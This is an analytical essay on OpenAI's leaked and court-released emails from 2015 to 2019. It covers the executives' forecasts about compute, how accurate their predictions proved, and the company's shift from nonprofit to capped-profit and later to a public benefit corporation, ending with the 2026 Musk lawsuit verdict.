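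## Private letters on computing power inside OpenAI

OpenAI's leaders had a better view of its prospects than any forecaster, and between 2016 and 2018 they often wrote to each other about computing power. Almost nobody else could read those letters until Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI then posted some of them on its website, and others became public as court documents. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts them in order and marks the source of each.

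Both sides chose what to release with a lawsuit in mind. OpenAI wanted to show that it had needed far more money than donors would give and that Musk knew this, while Musk wanted to show that his co-founders had misled him. OpenAI also blacked out some passages, a few several lines long. It probably didn't pick letters to make its leaders look far-sighted, because the ones it released contain many confident predictions that failed. A bigger problem is that most of the letters on computing were written to Musk, the laboratory's largest donor, by people who wanted his money, so their optimism may be partly salesmanship.

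### From missing ideas to bigger experiments

In February 2016, Musk wrote that he was surprised AI researchers were taking so long to "figure out concepts". Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, replied that concepts were only one of several unsolved problems. He wrote that researchers could not build AI yet because they lacked key ideas, and that computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell. Ideas came from top people, he wrote, while massive computer clusters were well worth having but "play a less important role".

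OpenAI was already looking for computing power that year. In April Musk asked the head of the chipmaker Nvidia for an early unit of a new supercomputer, according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. In September Altman sent Musk draft terms for a three-year deal in which OpenAI would pay Microsoft $10 million for computing power with a list price of $60 million. Musk objected to a clause that would have had OpenAI promote Microsoft's products, and Microsoft dropped it.

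By 12 June 2017, Sutskever's emphasis had changed completely. In the first of a series of fortnightly updates to Musk, he credited 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. Until recently, he explained, a large cluster had let Google run many experiments at once but could not speed up a single large one, so university laboratories could compete. New techniques now let hundreds of GPUs share one experiment, which could be 100 times bigger than one on a single machine and take about as long. He said the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to stay competitive had grown by a factor of 10 to 100, and OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within one or two months.

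The 95% is a figure of speech, since Sutskever gave no calculation for it. His argument also differed from the later scaling laws, because he described an engineering change that made it practical to work at a larger scale and did not claim that a model's error would fall along a predictable line.

The date of this change of mind matters for judging Open Philanthropy's grant of March 2017. In March 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had realised "in early 2017" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, would take vast amounts of compute and billions of dollars a year. If so, a well-connected donor might have heard about it just before making the grant. But the earliest supporting letter OpenAI has released dates from June, about ten weeks after the grant. In December 2016, Musk worried that OpenAI would not catch up with DeepMind, but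 he blamed its nonprofit form for a lack of urgency and did not mention chips. The evidence for the early 2017 date is therefore mostly what OpenAI's founders remembered while defending a lawsuit.

### Sutskever's letter of 12 July 2017

A month later Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a longer letter titled "The business of building AGI". He thought the past five years suggested that neural networks, among the earliest and simplest ideas in the field, had been right all along, and that researchers had lacked the hardware to make them work. This would explain why clever people had failed at AI for so long, which he wrote was the reason people assume it is hard.

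He then argued that what a computer can do in about ten days limits what researchers are likely to discover. Breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of what they were testing and can't improve it quickly, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. He compared AI to physics, where no amount of cleverness will reveal how the universe works if the particle accelerator is too small.

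Sutskever thought hardware alone was not enough, and he listed several missing ideas, such as how a system could use what it knows about one thing to learn another, and how it could look for underlying causes as a scientist does. But he expected researchers to find the right algorithms once they had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days.

That was the weakest step in the argument. Better hardware had helped researchers find good methods for recognising images and speech, but this is limited evidence about curiosity or scientific reasoning. The seven-to-ten-day rule was also doubtful, because OpenAI's sentiment network, which Sutskever had helped to build, had trained for a month, and GPT-1 would do the same.

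Sutskever wanted to increase OpenAI's cluster from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000, that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000, and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo. The new GPUs would cost at most $12 million to buy, or about $2,700 each, and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. Open Philanthropy's grant of $10 million a year would have covered little more than half of this request.

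Spending would then have to rise exponentially every year, though Sutskever saw reason to believe that OpenAI could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. The public had a very different idea of OpenAI's finances. Nine days after the letter, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017) introduced OpenAI's researchers as having "$1b at their disposal".

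The sums in the letters and notes rose quickly:

| Date | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Sutskever | $17 million to $18 million for GPUs over the next year, and under $10 billion of hardware to reach AGI |
| August 2017 | Shivon Zilis, Musk's adviser, after talking to Brockman and Sutskever | About $100 million for a data centre |
| November 2017 | Brockman's private notes | At most $150 million for 2018 |
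| December 2018 | Musk | Billions a year, immediately |
| March 2019 | Draft of OpenAI's announcement of its new company | Many billions in the coming years |

Brockman's notes are a useful check on the letters because he was not writing to persuade a donor. In the excerpt published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he wrote that more money would not make the laboratory move faster at that point. So in late 2017 OpenAI expected to need enormous sums later but was not yet short of money for its research.

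### How the predictions turned out

Sutskever's July letter included predictions for the next three years, one for the end of August, and one about the speed of chips.

| Prediction | At the deadline | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" by July 2020 | Wrong | Still wrong |
| AI settles a long-standing unproven theorem by July 2020 | Wrong for neural networks, though a conventional search program settled the last open case of Keller's conjecture, a 1930 problem in geometry, in 2019 | Right |
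| AI consistently wins programming contests by July 2020 | Wrong | Right. In 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the university world finals, and the best human team solved 11 |
| Convincing chatbots by July 2020, but none that passes the Turing test | Partly right. Google and Facebook had built chatbots that were plausible in short conversations | Right about chatbots, which now also pass some versions of the Turing test |
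| OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples by the end of August 2017 | Wrong | Still wrong |
| Hardware for deep learning gets ten times faster every year for four to five years | Wrong. Nvidia's leading chip became about eight times faster between 2017 and 2022 | Still wrong |

Only the chatbot prediction was even partly right by its deadline. The prediction about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a system, failed fastest. Eight days after promising a complete solution, Sutskever reported that OpenAI had made an adversarial example that fooled a camera from every angle. Four years later, Steinhardt's forecasting contest still included a test on adversarial images.

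But Sutskever's errors on mathematics were much smaller than those of most experts. He expected an AI-proved theorem about six years too early, while the 2016 survey's date for machines routinely proving theorems fit for top journals now looks more than thirty years too late. The two questions differ, but a donor would have done much better to trust Sutskever than the survey on mathematics, though his letter would have misled them badly on robotics.

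Sutskever's short-range predictions show a similar split between software and hardware. In June 2017 he predicted that OpenAI would master the one-against-one version of Dota 2, a competitive video game, within a month. Its program beat leading professionals on 11 August, about a month late. He had reported in July that nobody could beat it with odd strategies any more, but soon after its victory, visitors to the tournament found some that worked.

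He also promised that within six months a robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of balls. By 20 July the hand had solved the cube in simulation, and he expected the physical version to do so in September. OpenAI showed a physical hand solving the cube in October 2019, two years late, and it succeeded in only about a fifth of attempts on the hardest scrambles.

His most dramatic prediction was that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment could use so much compute that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He thought researchers would need another two to four years of experiments to find that algorithm, which put the likely date between 2023 and 2025. He gave no probability, so nobody can score the prediction strictly, but few people in the field thought AGI had arrived by the end of 2025.

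The $10 billion estimate has proved more accurate than the dates, at least for a single training run. In about a month, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could do 10^26 operations, the upper limit Kaplan gave for most of 2026's Claude models. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips would cost $3 billion. A leading laboratory spends far more than this on all its computing, and we still don't know whether any of these models will lead to AGI.

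### The bet on competing agents

The letters also show how OpenAI's leaders planned to use the compute. In June 2017 Sutskever called self-play, in which a program improves by competing against copies of itself, a "key path to AGI". The program's opponents are always about as good as it is, so each improvement makes the next contest harder, and there is no obvious point at which it must stop improving. A game with simple rules can have a very complicated best strategy, so the program can learn a great deal without human examples. In July Sutskever predicted that researchers would find the algorithm for AGI in "a competitive multiagent simulation".

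The idea was reasonable in 2017, and AlphaGo Zero seemed to confirm it that October. Its main weakness was that a program playing a game learns only what helps it win that game. Text written by people contains information about law, cooking and nearly everything else, so a program that predicts text has to learn some of it.

OpenAI had early evidence for text in its sentiment network of April 2017, but Sutskever didn't mention it in his June update. He covered Dota, learning new games, robotics and self-play, and brought up language only as something that simulated agents might invent. In January 2018 Brockman listed ten notable advances of the previous five years, including image generators, speech synthesis and translation. He left out the Transformer, which Google researchers had published seven months earlier.

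In April 2018, two months before GPT-1, Zilis spoke with Altman and then told Musk that the sharp improvement in OpenAI's Dota-playing program was making people there worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought.

By the end of 2018 language was getting more attention. On 17 December Altman sent Musk an update that started with Dota and robot hands, then reported fast progress on language. He hoped that within a year OpenAI could generate short stories and build a good dialogue bot. GPT-2 was writing passable stories two months later, but the dialogue bot took until ChatGPT in 2022. OpenAI blacked out the text between the passage on language and Altman's hopes for learning from unlabelled data, so it is harder to tell how much its leaders expected from language models by then than in 2017.

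Reinforcement learning, the method behind the game-playing programs, became important again. Amodei said in 2026 that training language models by trial and error on mathematics, code and other tasks was producing the same steady gains from compute as word prediction had. But these models had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas in 2017 Sutskever had hoped to get "something out of nothing".

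A donor who had read all the letters when they were written would have learned early that compute was becoming decisive and very expensive. But little in them would have corrected the public impression that work on games was the way to advance AI.

### Brockman's plan and Musk's estimate of 0%

On 31 January 2018, Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered that day with a three-year plan for OpenAI to build custom AI chips, a massive data centre and the best software team. He believed OpenAI was also on course to solve AI safety "at least in broad strokes" within those three years.

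By January 2021 OpenAI had its large computer, a machine with 10,000 GPUs that Microsoft had built and announced in May 2020. OpenAI had no chip of its own and did not announce one until October 2025. GPT-3 was good evidence that the software team was strong. Nobody has yet solved safety, even in outline.

Brockman wanted 100 staff by the end of 2018, 300 a year later and 900 by the end of 2020. OpenAI had about 100 in March 2019, only around 120 in early 2020, and fewer than 800 in late 2023. These targets depended on funding, so missing them is weaker evidence about his foresight than the failed prediction on safety. He also said he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, which would mean by January 2028.

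Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher whom Musk had hired for Tesla the year before, argued for scale more strongly than anyone else in the letters. He told Musk the same night that computing power would be necessary for AGI, "and possibly even sufficient". He argued that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that anyone could quickly copy a published improvement, so a laboratory's advantage came from its computers and data.

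Karpathy's advice on money was less accurate. He thought OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla, which might have working self-driving cars to sell in two to three years, and he could see no other way to get funding on Google's scale within a decade. The cars took much longer, and OpenAI found the money elsewhere. Karpathy worked for Musk, so he had a stake in the advice he gave, but his technical argument closely resembled the one Sutton published fourteen months later.

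Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. On 26 December that year he wrote that "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", its chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google was 0%, "Not 1%". He said that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately.

Musk's 0% is hard to refute because it applied only if OpenAI didn't change, and OpenAI did. In March 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Musk's claims about money are easier to check. OpenAI announced GPT-2 seven weeks after his email, with the resources it already had. In May 2020 it announced GPT-3, which *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes as the largest neural network anyone had trained, by more than a factor of ten, on an estimated $4.6 million of compute. OpenAI had clearly become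 relevant by 2020 without billions a year.

As of 2026, Musk looks right that a leading lab would eventually need billions every year. He was wrong about how soon, and his 0% estimate was far too confident for a contest that depended on unpredictable research. He had told Sutskever in 2016 that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, which can be a sensible rule for running a company but will distort a forecast.

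### Amodei's memo on compute

The document that might change this picture most is a memo by Dario Amodei called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it in 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The main claim was that clever new techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients. He thought he had listed seven:

- the amount of compute
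- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- a training goal that can keep driving improvement as the system grows
- two technical conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable

The memo covered robotics and the trial-and-error learning behind AlphaGo and Dota as well as language models, so Amodei did not bet on a single route as Sutskever and Brockman had. But this breadth makes the hypothesis hard to test. If a huge training run disappoints, a defender can blame the quality of the data or the choice of goal. The hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with Kaplan's statement in 2026 that better algorithms had been the main source of recent progress, unless many of those algorithms were better ways of supplying the ingredients on the list.

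No dated copy of the memo seems to be public, and Amodei has given conflicting accounts of when he wrote it. He told Patel that he had held the hypothesis since 2017, but also that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the memo, which would mean the summer of 2018. He remembered Sutton's essay of March 2019 as coming a couple of years after the memo, which suggests 2017.

His memories of how confident he was vary too. He told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that he formed his view of scaling gradually between 2014 and 2017. At Baidu, he saw speech recognition improve consistently with more layers, data and training time, and he later saw the same pattern in Dota and robotics. GPT-1 convinced him about language. Yet in the 2026 interview he recalled that when he "first saw the scaling back in 2019" he gave it about a 50% chance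 of leading where he hoped. He also told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future co-founders at Anthropic were among the first to recognise the scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020.

These accounts are consistent if Amodei suspected in 2017 that compute mattered everywhere, became convinced about language in 2018 and saw precise measurements in 2019. That is plausible given his work on Deep Speech 2 and "AI and compute", but it is a reconstruction from interviews he gave after scaling had made him famous. The Information reported that he wrote early OpenAI memos on computers with no internet connection to keep hackers out, so the missing copy isn't suspicious in itself.

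The memo's date matters because Amodei was close to Karnofsky. If Amodei wrote it early in 2017, Karnofsky could have heard its argument before Open Philanthropy committed the money to OpenAI. If he wrote it just after GPT-1 came out, it was far too late to affect the grant.

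## Documents on OpenAI's change from charity to capped-profit company

Musk suggested putting a company beside the charity three weeks before OpenAI's launch. OpenAI's leaders later said the cost of computing had forced them to take investors' money, but his suggestion came before any of their letters on computing.

### The founding papers

In November 2015 Altman planned to set up OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit and pay its researchers a salary plus shares in start-ups backed by Y Combinator, the investment firm he ran. Musk thought this would muddle their incentives. "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit," he wrote on 20 November. A C corp is the usual American form of company, with shareholders who expect a return.

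Musk's remark describes something like what OpenAI became in 2019, and OpenAI quotes it to show that he questioned the nonprofit from the start. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was complaining about staff pay and did not say that a charity might run out of money. He then helped to launch the nonprofit. Still, the remark shows that the founders saw the legal form as a practical choice. Outside donors could not have learned this from the public documents.

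Altman's first sketch, from June 2015, also mixed charity with business, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A foundation would own the technology, and researchers would have "significant financial upside" that did not depend on what they built. He proposed that five people govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder. The emails don't show whether Altman asked Moskovitz.

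OpenAI's public announcement in December 2015 described a nonprofit that would build value for everyone instead of for shareholders, though it also said OpenAI expected to work with companies to develop and deploy technology. The certificate of incorporation, which anyone could order from the state of Delaware, said OpenAI would make its technology open source "when applicable". The certificate also irrevocably dedicated the organisation's property to its charitable purposes and ruled out private gain.

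That last provision stopped the charity from handing its property to private owners, but still allowed it to create a company and let investors buy part of it, as American charities may do. A donor might have taken the provision as a guarantee that OpenAI would never go commercial. A lawyer could have corrected this in 2015, so a donor could have known from the beginning that it was possible, but the documents gave little help in judging how likely it was.

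### What OpenAI meant by open

On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that everyone would be able to use whatever it developed. Three weeks later, his colleagues were privately planning for a time when OpenAI would no longer make everything it developed available to everyone.

On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the court documents, warned Musk that giving AI away might make it more dangerous, and sent him a Scott Alexander essay arguing this. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever replied within the hour that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and Musk answered "Yup". Sutskever reasoned that if AI began improving very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote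 that the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

In this letter, Sutskever gave recruitment as a reason to share research and safety as his reason for sharing less later. Critics of OpenAI have read the letter as proof that its openness was a recruiting slogan, and what he said about recruitment partly supports them. But OpenAI was soon willing to tell outsiders that it might share less for safety's sake. In March 2016 a fact checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that OpenAI might later hold back a dangerous technology while still giving away "all the benefits" of its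 research. Musk approved the wording, so *Wired* probably had this qualified answer a year before Open Philanthropy's grant.

Many donors who worried about AI would have welcomed the caution, since Alexander's essay had publicly argued for it. They could more easily have missed that a laboratory might one day charge for its best work if it kept that work private, since it would have little to sell if it published everything. Nothing in the letter suggests that Sutskever had this commercial use in mind.

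### Microsoft's discount

In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, which shows how much a large company could already do for it. At list prices, the $50 million discount was worth more than either Musk's total donations or Open Philanthropy's grant. Its real value was probably smaller, because large customers seldom pay list prices.

The publicity that Musk objected to included a joint appearance by Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a Microsoft conference. Four days later Microsoft dropped that condition and offered a $50 million agreement that either side could end at any time. Musk accepted, provided Microsoft did not use the deal in its "active messaging".

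OpenAI announced the partnership in November 2016, but the draft terms were confidential. A donor about to give $30 million could probably have asked to see the final terms, which would have shown that OpenAI's computing already depended on a company's goodwill. But cheap computing also helps a charity remain a charity, so the deal was only weak evidence in early 2017 about what OpenAI would become.

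### The negotiations of 2017

The first surviving plan for a for-profit OpenAI dates from about four months after Open Philanthropy's grant. On 13 July 2017, the day after Sutskever sent his letter on the need for far more computing power, Brockman and Musk discussed merging OpenAI with Cerebras, an AI chip start-up. According to Brockman's message that evening, Musk said that a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now", and Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

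On 21 July Brockman set out three stages for OpenAI. It would remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit working on research and hardware in 2018, and later become a government project, at a date marked "??". OpenAI created the for-profit a year later than planned and has not become a government project.

By then the founders agreed on having a company but disagreed about who would control it. Shivon Zilis, Musk's adviser, reported in August that Brockman and Sutskever insisted on an ironclad agreement that nobody would have absolute control over AGI. Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares, and in September he proposed appointing four of the board's first seven members. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but expected the board to grow to about 16, which would reduce his influence to a quarter. On 15 September his wealth manager registered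 a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit.

Five days later Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same letter they told Altman they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive. Musk replied within ten minutes that they should either start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay, since otherwise he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup".

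Altman then wrote, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" He may have meant it, but OpenAI's largest donor had just threatened to leave, so saying anything else would have been risky. By the following March Altman was designing a way for companies to invest. He could have sincerely preferred a charity and later concluded that it couldn't raise enough. On 22 September he told Zilis that he saw a definite path to tens of millions of dollars in donations and was unsure about more. Brockman and Sutskever thought hundreds of millions were possible.

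In her report of that conversation, Zilis wrote that, according to Altman, "Holden was irked by the move to for-profit" and might give substantially more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman suggested a figure of $100 million but said there was no firm commitment. Holden is almost certainly Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, who by then had a seat on OpenAI's board. If the report is accurate, Karnofsky knew of the plan and objected to it about six months after the grant and eighteen months before the public learned of it.

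The evidence is third-hand, because Zilis was telling Musk what Altman had told her about Karnofsky. Altman also had a reason to make other donors sound generous while Musk was withholding money. The $100 million is therefore doubtful. Altman seems to have had less reason to invent Karnofsky's annoyance, which put him in an awkward position too.

### Brockman's private notes

Brockman and Sutskever still wanted to form a company after the quarrel. Brockman's notes from 6 November 2017, which Musk's lawyers obtained for the lawsuit, record that the two had concluded "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI, he went on to rank three options, from best to worst: a public benefit corporation with suitable controls, a nonprofit with plenty of money, and leaving to start something else.

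Brockman also worried about what to tell Musk. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." He also wrote that turning the nonprofit into a company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

Musk's lawyers presented these lines as proof that his co-founders had hidden their plans from him. OpenAI answered that Musk had demanded a formal commitment, with two more board seats for himself and promises that Brockman and Sutskever would not leave for some time. By OpenAI's account, Brockman was explaining why he should not make a promise he might break, and he never made it. That fits most of the notes, but it fits less well with Brockman's prediction that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end", because by writing "correctly" Brockman conceded much of Musk's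 charge.

The dispute over honesty matters less for judging what was knowable, because on either account two of OpenAI's four leaders preferred a company by November 2017 but would have accepted a well-funded charity. The change was therefore likely, but a large enough donation might still have prevented it.

Brockman's notes also record Musk's doubt that donors would give that much. Musk said that he had provided 70% of the cash and that "dustin donated but doesn't even show up personally", probably a reference to Moskovitz. He expected donors to "run to the hills" if they saw that OpenAI needed $10 billion. His doubt was reasonable, since that was more than seventy times the roughly $135 million that OpenAI's nonprofit raised from all its donors.

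### The plans behind the Charter

After the talks with Musk failed, OpenAI's leaders kept looking for ways to bring in investors. The public saw little of this for more than a year.

| Date | Step | Who could have known at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | A plan to raise $10 billion by selling digital coins through a for-profit subsidiary, abandoned within weeks | OpenAI's leaders, Musk's circle and some of the safety staff |
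| March 2018 | A plan to let four or five large companies invest, with returns capped at 50 times their money | OpenAI's leaders, Musk's circle and the companies |
| 9 April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter | Anyone |
| Late April 2018 | A plan to raise a first round within four to six weeks, largely from the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman | OpenAI's leaders, Musk's circle and likely investors |
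| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces the capped-profit company | Anyone |

According to OpenAI, Musk at first supported the coin sale and said it solved the problem of long-term funding. Some of the safety staff had misgivings, and by the end of January Musk had also turned against it because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. On 31 January Brockman wrote to him that potential backers had an "appetite" for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. He added that OpenAI should try its best to "remain a non-profit" to keep the moral high ground.

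The Charter, a statement of OpenAI's principles, was the main public clue from this period. It said, "We anticipate needing to marshal substantial resources to fulfill our mission", and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and "stakeholders" that could compromise broad benefit. It said OpenAI's main duty was to humanity but did not mention that OpenAI was a nonprofit.

Anyone who knew of the 50-fold cap could have recognised that this passage of the Charter described an organisation that expected to have investors. To everyone else it was ambiguous, since a university might also say that it needs substantial resources and mean donations. The Charter should still have made a careful reader think it somewhat more likely that OpenAI would take investors, mainly because it mentioned conflicts of interest over money.

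That month *The New York Times* reported on OpenAI's 2016 tax return, which OpenAI had to make public because it was a charity. OpenAI spent about $11 million that year, including more than $7 million on pay and benefits, and paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million. The return was solid evidence that a charity had to compete with technology companies for staff, but it became public more than a year after Open Philanthropy's grant.

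### How the cap worked

In March 2019 OpenAI created a partnership called OpenAI LP, moved most of its roughly 100 employees into it, and let outsiders invest. Hoffman and the venture firm Khosla Ventures invested first. OpenAI limited their returns to 100 times what they put in, twice the cap Altman had discussed a year earlier. It expected to set lower caps for later investors.

An investor who puts in $10 million for a right to 1% of everything the company pays out can receive at most $1 billion in total.

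| Total paid out over the company's life | Investor's 1% without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives from this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The cap makes no difference in the first two cases, although the investor makes ten times the original stake in one and a hundred times in the other. It matters only if the company becomes one of the most valuable in history.

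The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in it. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their profits. Altman later told Musk that the board could also cancel all the equity if safety required it.

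Critics and defenders accepted these facts but disagreed about how much money OpenAI was likely to make. A critic on Hacker News noted that early investors in Google had made about 20 times their money, so a 100-fold limit would hardly restrain anyone. Brockman replied that a company that built AGI would create far more value than any existing business. In that case, nearly all of the gains would go to the nonprofit. The cap was therefore a promise to give away most of a fortune that depended on building AGI, and anyone who thought AGI unlikely had reason to see OpenAI as an ordinary start-up.

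There was also reason to doubt that the change was necessary. Oren Etzioni, who ran the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, argued that charities could compete and pointed to important results that had cost little. GPT-2, announced a month before the change, seemed to support his argument. OpenAI had a stronger argument about future costs, which it had made public in its 2018 analysis of training compute.

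The board's powers were harder to assess. They were formally strong, but a company that needs billions of dollars can't easily ignore its investors, and directors depend on managers for information. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Someone in 2019 could have foreseen that the board might struggle to use its powers, but could hardly have predicted those events.

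The announcement was less frank than the draft Altman had sent Musk five days earlier, which said, "We haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit". The published version said that no existing legal structure offered the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. But it did say that OpenAI would need billions of dollars, and from that day anyone who followed the laboratory could see that it was no longer purely a charity.

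### From Microsoft's billion to ordinary shares

OpenAI's plans for making money also changed quickly and in public. In the March draft, OpenAI said it would develop technology, not commercial products, though it was open to "non-distracting" income such as licensing. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI explained that building a product would mean changing its focus, so it would instead license some of its technology, preferably to Microsoft.

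Eleven months later OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. In September 2020 it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the model's underlying technology, although other customers could still use the model through OpenAI. Musk wrote on Twitter that this seemed "the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". By then anyone could see that OpenAI was becoming a commercial business, and could compare each step with what it had said a year before.

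The cap lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, whose returns are uncapped. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors. In January 2026 OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, nearly a thousand times what the nonprofit had raised in donations.

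Whether the nonprofit gained from this exchange depends on how large OpenAI becomes. Under the old rules, it would have received little beyond its own stake if the company were moderately successful, but nearly everything if the company made many trillions of dollars. Now it has a valuable share either way, but investors keep most of the extreme gains. It also has a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which restores part of what it gave up. A donor who accepted the cap in 2019 because of those extreme cases would have good reason to feel let down. The cap's removal was much harder to foresee than its creation, because in 2019 OpenAI presented the cap as the way it would keep to its mission.

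### The verdict and the date of notice

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. He argued that they had unjustly enriched themselves and broken a charitable trust, an obligation to use his donations for the purpose he intended. He lost on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial.

The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that they also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped it do so. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that she adopted the jury's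 finding and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it.

Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Three days after the verdict, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still reported only that he intended to appeal, not that he had filed. The judge had suggested that an appeal would be difficult, since appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact.

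Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years over unjust enrichment, so the cut-off dates for his August 2024 suit were 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022. But the period does not start while a person has no reason to suspect harm and "could not have discovered those facts with reasonable diligence", as quoted in *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026). Musk said he realised what had happened only in 2022, when he learned that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion. That would have made both claims timely.

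OpenAI's lawyers responded by pointing to what Elon Musk had known earlier. He admitted that he had received a term sheet for the for-profit arm and had known about Microsoft's $1 billion investment. The lawyers also cited his 2020 tweet about Microsoft.

Musk had a reasonable answer. He testified that a company with capped profits did not violate the nonprofit's purpose, and that Altman had reassured him after the tweet that OpenAI was keeping to its mission. Altman had told him in a covering note to the 2019 draft that investors "should never expect a profit". Subburam used an AI legal tool to draft arguments for both sides and thought both were strong. The judge had also found enough disagreement about the facts to hold a trial.

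The jury decided only whether the time limits barred Musk's claims, as the verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows. The legal test covers what he should have discovered as well as what he knew, and the jurors did not say which event should have alerted him or whether he actually understood what it meant. FindLaw therefore overstated the verdict when it wrote that the jury had concluded Musk was aware of the change before 2021.

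So the verdict implies that Musk, a donor with unusual access, was on notice of the charitable trust claim by August 2021 at the latest. It does not show that he could have foreseen the change when he began giving in 2016, or that Open Philanthropy could have foreseen it in March 2017. Legal notice depends on when an injured person had enough reason to investigate a harm that had already happened, whereas foreseeability depends on how likely the harm was beforehand.

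A donor who thought in March 2017 that OpenAI had a 20% chance of taking investors within a few years would have shown good foresight but had nothing to sue over. The announcement of OpenAI LP two years later would have made the donor certain, and the period for suing might have begun then. If a court later ruled that the donor had waited too long, its ruling would depend on the 2019 announcement and would not be evidence about whether 20% had been a sensible estimate.

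A donor who gives in instalments can still use information that comes too late for the first payment when deciding on the next. Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million in 2017, the year of the quarrel over control of OpenAI, but kept paying its office rent until 2020, a year after it announced that investors could profit from its work.

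## What DeepMind and Anthropic showed about the path of AI labs

Three leading AI labs took early money from people worried about AI risk: first DeepMind, then OpenAI, then Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in March 2017, DeepMind was the only earlier case it could learn from, and outsiders could see only part of what had happened there. Anthropic's first investors, in May 2021, could study both DeepMind and OpenAI.

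### DeepMind's backers and the sale to Google

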